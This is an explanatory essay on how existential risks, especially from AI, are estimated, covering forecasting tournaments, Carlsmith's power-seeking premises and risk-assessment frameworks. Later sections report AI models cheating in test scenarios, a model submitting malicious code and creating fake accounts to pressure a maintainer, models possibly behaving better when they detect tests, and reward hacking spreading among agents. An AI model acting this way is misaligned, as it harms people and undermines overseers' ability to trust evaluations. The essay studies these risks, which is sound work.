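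Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with present arsenals to kill everyone. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he later judged that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and a new arms race looked likely. He also thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen because the highest emissions and the most extreme warming had become less plausible.

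### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's estimates can't show whether other careful people would reach similar numbers, or whether they would agree after hearing each other's arguments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed new tournaments that would keep scoring people on short-range questions while also testing ways to improve long-range debates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

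The 169 participants worked in four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote their reasons. Next they joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went, and the organisers offered prizes for good written reasoning.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions that run past 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. If careful people tend towards the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth. In an earlier randomised experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as Brier scoring did. But a forecaster can also earn the reward by correctly predicting a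 mistake the others share.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
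|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The figures for AI come from a summary by Hadshar, those for nuclear war from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and those for disease from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* For natural events other than disease, Wash Park Prophet (2023) reports a median probability of catastrophe of 0.09% among experts and 0.05% among superforecasters. Both groups therefore considered human-made causes to be far more dangerous than asteroids and volcanoes.

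The experts and superforecasters disagree much more about extinction than about catastrophe. For engineered pathogens, the experts' median is about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but 100 times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median implies, roughly, that one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction according to the experts, and one in 80 according to the superforecasters. Much of the dispute is therefore about how severe a catastrophe would be rather than how often attacks or accidents would happen.

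Some of the expert figures come from very few people. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey on pathogens, and eight of the 14 who had started the tournament were graduate students. That survey also excluded written arguments, because the funders feared that discussion might spread dangerous ideas. About half of all the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider extinction a leading concern. Still, experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters in other samples. In Williams and colleagues' nuclear survey, the experts' median estimate was five times the superforecasters'.

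Williams found that the specialists' median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with their median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or may have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Both answers could also be right if nearly all the danger comes after 2050.

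Forecasters also disagreed about how often pathogens had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams thought it had happened about once every three centuries, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The final medians for natural pathogens were lower, at 8% for the specialists and under 4% for the superforecasters. Both groups cut the historical rate heavily because of modern medicine, though some forecasters noted that travel and ageing populations raise the risk.

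### Why the two sides did not converge

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

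People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease as well. This suggests that their estimates partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is, in addition to any view about a particular technology. Some participants also gave practical reasons why disagreements persisted, saying that replies took more than a week to arrive and that long comment threads were a poor place to settle complicated ones.

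The Institute could have given more weight to the people who best predicted others' forecasts. The top fifth of experts by that measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters did well on this measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

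In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. This is more useful than averaging the two estimates, because neither side believes the midpoint.

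### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

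| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results don't necessarily support the experts' higher estimates of the danger, because the experts also expected more from other technologies, where they did worse than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may have expected technology in general to move faster, which would explain why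 their forecasts were better on AI but worse on climate technology.

Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, and such rules do well on those.

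The check was also meant to show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, but it could not. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The check covered only 38 questions, and more will resolve in 2030, but so far forecasters' short-range accuracy gives no reason to prefer a high or a low estimate of long-range risk.

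Participants stopped revising these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A follow-up survey gives some idea of how faster progress in AI would change them. The superforecasters who answered it gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, rising to 1% if AI systems able to replace human workers cheaply in every job arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming this timing reduces the experts' estimate only from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of their disagreement is about what such systems would do rather than when they would arrive.

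### Forecasts of epidemics that AI makes easier

Questions that cover a single year and state their conditions give forecasters more information. In 2025 Bridget Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problems. A constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a ten-year risk of about 3%, and 1.5% gives about 14%.

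Most participants did not expect an AI to pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. Taken at face value, this means the experts' estimate for the present should be nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But in the trial with 153 novices, models that excelled on written tests helped much less in a laboratory, so experts who assumed that the test measured practical help may have raised their estimates too far.

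Williams and colleagues also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies and governments both took precautions. AI companies would keep the weights of their strongest models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and guard against users who try to trick the models. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase in risk from AI. The comparison may be more reliable than either estimate alone, because an expert who tends to guess high would probably do so in both cases. But it assumes that the safeguards work as described.

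### A Delphi study of AI risks

The largest recent exercise covers a shorter period and a much wider set of harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated up to 24 risks for the period to 2030, skipping those they didn't know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

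| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, current practice | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks that use AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to neglect safety | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. All 24 stayed at 5% or more even with pragmatic efforts.

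These estimates are far higher than those from the 2022 tournament, where AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, mainly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of annual world output. If respondents added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year of fraud would have been enough. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some AI harms already cost more than that each year.

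Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the tournament organisers reported medians. The difference matters for the catastrophic level, because the experts disagreed most about how many points to give it. Some experts had nominated themselves, and all the experts rated their own specialities, which may be the areas that worry them most.

The 18 risks should not be combined into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone design a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030, but the researchers warn against reading the results this way. The study is most useful for ranking AI risks against each other, though the experts' rankings varied with the question. "Overreliance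 and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

### How the wording changes the answer

A public survey run alongside the 2022 tournament casts doubt on all answers about very small probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal recounts that 912 college graduates gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X".

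| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer is 750,000 times the second for extinction in general, and 600,000 times for AI. The two sets of answers can't both be even roughly right. The most likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. In daily life, people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, but they see "1 in X" when they read about lotteries and lightning. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

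A researcher at the Institute expected that asking for percentages would inflate the answers of experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to small probabilities and many had settled views beforehand. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for percentages had inflated the superforecasters' answers only tenfold, correcting for it would lower their figure for extinction from AI from 0.38% to 0.038%.

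A related error comes from trying to be modest. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing much about an event is no reason to give it a 1 in 20 chance. Experts can make the same error when they lack evidence. In a survey titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

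### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They start from the principle that a state owes people a justification they could reasonably accept when it restricts what they may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. A probability estimate can provide that justification only if it has a sound basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases.

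Narayanan and Kapoor consider three bases for estimating the probability that AI causes human extinction. The first is past cases, but extinction caused by AI has no reference class. The second is a reliable theory, such as the physics that links an asteroid's size to its effects, but nobody has one for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

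Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one can't tell from even a good track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two apart by Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about 100 million.

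This example proves less than they suggest, because only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If every question concerned a one-in-a-million event, about 300 would be enough to reveal the second forecaster's error, because by the rule of three, 300 events with a 1% chance each would all fail to happen only 5% of the time. Their other point about track records is stronger. Someone good at predicting elections, or even rare accidents, may have no skill at predicting what an advanced AI would do, and nothing in the 2025 accuracy check suggests otherwise.

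Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they hold that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. In one of the few relevant tests so far, forecasters underestimated AI progress, though those forecasts were about what AI could do and not about harm.

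The most common reply, which Graves made about nuclear war, is that declining to estimate a risk amounts to an assumption about it. If a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, it pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A government that weighs costs against benefits and rejects the rule is acting as though the chance is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader made a similar point by asking why the policies should not also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a claim about probability.

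Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They are right that the surveys can't establish whether the chance of extinction from AI is nearer 0.1% or 10%. How much this matters depends on the decision. A rule that is justified at a risk of 0.01% would be worth having by both the experts' median estimate and the superforecasters'. A rule that is justified only if the risk is at least 1% would be worth having only if the experts are right, and nobody knows how to settle their disagreement with the superforecasters.

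Defenders of numerical estimates also argue that numbers make disagreement visible. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may discover that one means 10% and the other 0.01%. Because Ord gave numbers, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* could pinpoint a disagreement with him, doubting his rating of "other environmental damage" as ten times more dangerous than natural pandemics. But published figures also anchor later ones, and people may then mistake a shared starting point for independent agreement. Titotal thinks that extinction estimates confuse people more often than they inform them.

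A single probability is also a poor guide to action because it includes a guess about what governments will do. A forecaster might give a low figure because she expects strict safety rules. If a minister then dropped the rules because the risk looked low, her figure would be too low. Williams regards this as a limitation of the 2022 tournament and suggests asking for the risk with and without particular policies, as the 2025 epidemic forecasts did.

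## Putting a number on loss of control over AI

Loss of control over AI is the hardest of the four human-made dangers to estimate. Terrorists and heads of state have left long records of behaviour, but AI systems that plan and act on their own have existed for only a few years. Their abilities also change within months, as Anthropic's biology exercises showed with its September and November 2026 models.

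No past accident is of the same kind either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that contamination from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system pursuing a goal could work against the people trying to stop it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing AI to asking a traditional risk assessor to model a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

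Surveys have produced median estimates of the risk of losing control over AI, but they can't show why one person says 0.1% and another says 10%. Breaking the risk into steps can at least show which steps people disagree about.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered one route to existential catastrophe by 2070. In this route, a capable AI system with the wrong goals may try to gain power over people and keep it, because more power helps with almost any goal. He split the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones were true.

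| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
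| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised programs might do the same jobs without any system that plans. On the third, he thought developers who select AI systems by their behaviour don't directly control what goals the systems end up with. But he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and fifty years is a long time to find solutions.

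Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come before a trillion-dollar one, which would give people a chance to react. Companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. He still put the fourth premise at 65% because many developers would be competing and some would be careless. He put the fifth at only 40% because a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and even damage on that scale would leave humanity far from losing all its power.

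The product is very sensitive to these numbers. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. When Carlsmith used low and high values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would be enough, bringing the product to 12%.

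### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and twelve of them let it publish their comments. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%. The median was about 3%. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose answers Carlsmith discusses in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

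The table compares Carlsmith and the superforecasters with two of the reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the "AI 2027" scenario.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
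| 3. Harder to make safe | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about whether such AI will be possible by 2070. Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, and nearly all of the gap comes from the third premise, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and the fifth, where they differ by a factor of 190. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. They expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but also expected people to limit the damage.

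The sixth premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, is partly a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith that it is almost certainly true, the product of their probabilities would have more than doubled. Carlsmith gives this as one reason for not deferring to them. He lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing their numbers but found few of their written arguments persuasive.

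### Whether splitting a claim lowers the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one common error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to say they are 95% sure of anything, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 51% for a claim with three steps, 26% with six and 11% with ten, even if every step is nearly certain. *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that refusing to give high probabilities can push almost any claim towards zero in this way.

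The standard example is the election forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 US Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which makes 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning gave 25%, while prediction markets gave about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that a forecaster must estimate each stage assuming that every earlier stage has already happened. Silver had probably kept picturing Trump as he looked at the start, although a candidate who has won four hard contests is stronger than he first appeared.

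The same could be true of AI. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them, so the fifth premise should look more likely than it does today. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a shorter version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He gave its three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and thought even this was probably too low because of the fallacy.

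Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He agreed that his figure was a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. But he argued that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong together. His own three-step version also came to about 5%. That is a weak check, as he admitted, because he had adjusted the numbers to be consistent.

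The superforecasters' answers give some idea of how large the effect is. Their direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of their medians, and Kokotajlo's direct estimate was one and a half times the product of his estimates for each premise. Part of each gap has other causes. For example, the median for each premise can come from a different forecaster, and Kokotajlo may have been counting other routes to catastrophe. But even a fivefold bias is much smaller than the millionfold differences between reviewers.

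On the other hand, a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because each step follows naturally from the last and people overlook the many other ways events could go. Carlsmith shared this doubt. He called his scenario "a very specific way things could go" and suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. He added that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

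Listing many separate routes to disaster can also exaggerate the risk, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 5%. An assessor who is unwilling to go below 5% for any route will put that chance at about 40%.

Putting the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that this seemed like a lot of confidence, but people are rightly far more confident than that about most disasters they can imagine. So the argument is a reason to raise the estimate only if there is already good evidence of danger.

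Soares and some other reviewers thought that Carlsmith had the structure backwards, and that survival requires many things to go right. The choice matters a great deal. If a catastrophe requires six failures that are each 90% likely, its probability is 53%, but if safety requires six successes that are each 90% likely, 53% is the probability of safety. The rules of probability can't settle which structure is right, because that depends on whether a single safeguard would be enough.

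### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew this structure as a fault tree. They considered AI that designs better versions of itself until it is far more intelligent than people in every respect. For a catastrophe to follow, six conditions must all hold:

- Such a superintelligence is physically possible, and people are able to start the process that leads to it.
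- Someone builds the first self-improving system.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not adopt safe goals of its own accord.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Each condition branches further. For example, the first system might have a new design or copy a human brain, and copying a brain would require three separate technologies to work. Most levels also have a branch for "other" causes, like the last line in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios. The tree shows where measures such as review boards for risky research could lower the risk.

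Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous figures would need much more research. They also did not know how to join some of the tree's branches. For example, developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or correct them while it improves. Barrett and Baum were unsure whether one successful attempt would be enough or both would have to succeed, so they marked that junction "AND/OR?".

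Suppose, for illustration, that two attempts to give an AI safe goals each have an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 9% if one success is enough and 51% if both must succeed. An assessor who thinks the two cases equally likely would average these to 30%, although the chance is not 30% in either case.

Carlsmith's argument does not require AI to improve itself rapidly, so the two models cover different scenarios. The tree is better for finding gaps in an argument, and his six premises are better for finding where two people disagree.

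### Bands instead of single figures

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can give precise probabilities for such events, and ask assessors to choose between broad bands. Most of their likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six bands, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. A table assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each pair of likelihood and severity bands.

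An assessor considers an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each, she writes out the steps by which harm could occur and estimates the probability of each step, using test results where they are relevant. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence for one step in one scenario, and she has to judge how closely the test resembled real use. She also records her assumptions so that others can see which ones affect the result.

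The bands discourage false precision, but they can hide large disagreements. Carlsmith's question can illustrate this, although the framework is meant for one AI system over a period such as one or five years. For the worst severity band, both his original 5% and his later figure of more than 10% give level 9. Thorstad's 1 in 5 million is at least 250,000 times smaller but gives level 6, only three levels lower.

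When team members still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest estimate they consider well justified, which raises the result. The overall score is the highest level any scenario received, which can understate the combined risk. Ten independent scenarios with a 1% chance each give a nearly 10% chance that at least one happens, but they would get the same score as a single one.

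Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different teams may not reach the same risk level and that estimates for events that have never happened can't be checked well. They argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate with written reasons is still more useful than calling a risk "plausible". That seems right for deciding which dangers to examine first, but such an estimate is less useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

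### What tests of current models add

Researchers can study how current AI models behave, even though they can't observe a loss of control over advanced AI. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

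A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute ran a test with internet access enabled and hacking safeguards disabled. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

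These rates are not probabilities of catastrophe. A cheating rate of 0.8% means that cheating occurred in 0.8% of runs in scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and nobody knows how often similar opportunities to cheat arise in ordinary use. Cheating on a task is also far less serious than the trillion-dollar damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, let alone the outcome in the fifth.

A large number of harmless incidents also doesn't show that the risk is low. Suppose AI agents cheat 3 million times in a year without causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of catastrophe per case is probably below one in a million. But at that limit, 3 million cases a year would cause three catastrophes a year on average, so a high annual risk remains possible. As with false alarms about nuclear attack, the count helps only if someone can judge how close each case came to disaster.

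A rate measured in a test may not hold elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues warn that observing a model in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it behaves in other settings. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The lower rate could mean that the models are safer or that they behave better when they detect a test.

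Agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among those that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Multiplying single-agent failure rates as if they were independent would therefore badly underestimate the chance that many agents fail together.

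Observations like these are still evidence about particular premises. They fit the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, since companies have tried to train such behaviour out of their models. If an assessor thinks the results are twice as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, Bayes' theorem raises the premise's probability from Carlsmith's 40% to 57%, and the final product from 5.1% to 7.3%. Treating three such findings as independent would raise the product to 11%, but it would count much of the same evidence repeatedly, because developers train their models in similar ways.

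The findings could also lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, because they are warnings of the kind Carlsmith hoped for and they came before any great harm. Whether they reduce the risk depends on how developers and governments respond, which the tests don't measure.

### When the expected date moves closer

All of Carlsmith's probabilities are for events by 2070, so they should change when forecasts of AI progress change. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research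 at one company.

Anyone who accepts this forecast should give the first premise a probability close to 100%. With Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged, this raises his product only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because he already thought such AI more likely than not by 2070. The increase is larger for people who thought it unlikely by then. The philosopher David Wallace, another reviewer, gave the first premise 10% and the whole argument about 2%. If he became certain of the first premise and kept his other answers, his total would rise to 17%.

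The effect can be much larger for a forecast with an early deadline. The chance of a catastrophe by some date is

chance that such AI arrives by then × chance of catastrophe by then if it does

Suppose an assessor puts the second factor at 4% for 2030. If she raises the chance of arrival by 2030 from 10% to 80%, her estimate rises from 0.4% to 3.2%, although she has learned nothing new about how dangerous such AI would be.

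Early arrival could also make the later premises more likely. Carlsmith hoped developers would learn to build safe systems partly because they would have fifty years to do it, and Soares would give much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. If having less time raised the third and fifth premises from 40% to 50% each, with the first at 100%, the product would be 12%. More than half of the increase over Carlsmith's original estimate would come from those two judgements about safety, on which the reviewers disagreed most.

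## Estimating severity and comparing unlike risks

Carlsmith's premises give a 14% chance that AI systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but a 5% chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe. The second figure is lower because an existential catastrophe is a much worse outcome. Seth Baum, who directs the research institute GCRI, pointed out in a 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues that a probability of catastrophe means little without a severity threshold, the least harm that counts as a catastrophe.

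Beard and colleagues had set their threshold at the collapse of civilisation. Baum objected that most of the studies they reviewed estimated how likely a nuclear war or an eruption was, and not how likely it was to do that much harm. He splits the probability in two:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that its severity reaches the threshold

The second factor depends largely on how well survivors cope, so it needs different evidence from the first.

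### Thresholds in use

Some thresholds are now law. California's SB 53, a 2025 act on the most capable AI models, treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to estimate systemic risks as well as model them. But EU law defines those risks by their reach and effects without setting a number of deaths, so two companies could estimate the chance of events of very different sizes.

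Willis and colleagues quote a much higher threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, which Cernev proposed in a paper for the United Nations. The 1918 influenza passes it, as do several wars and famines. Cancer also kills about 10 million people a year, so the threshold only makes sense for sudden or new events.

| Source | Smallest event that counts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
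| Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage |
| Cernev | Over 10 million deaths or over $10 trillion of damage |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament | Over 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) killed within five years |
| Bostrom's "devastation" | 15% of humanity killed, or over half of world output lost for more than a decade |

These choices can change a probability enormously. If event sizes followed a power law with an α of 0.71, as those of severe epidemics do, events that killed at least 50 people would be about 130,000 times as common as events that killed at least 800 million.

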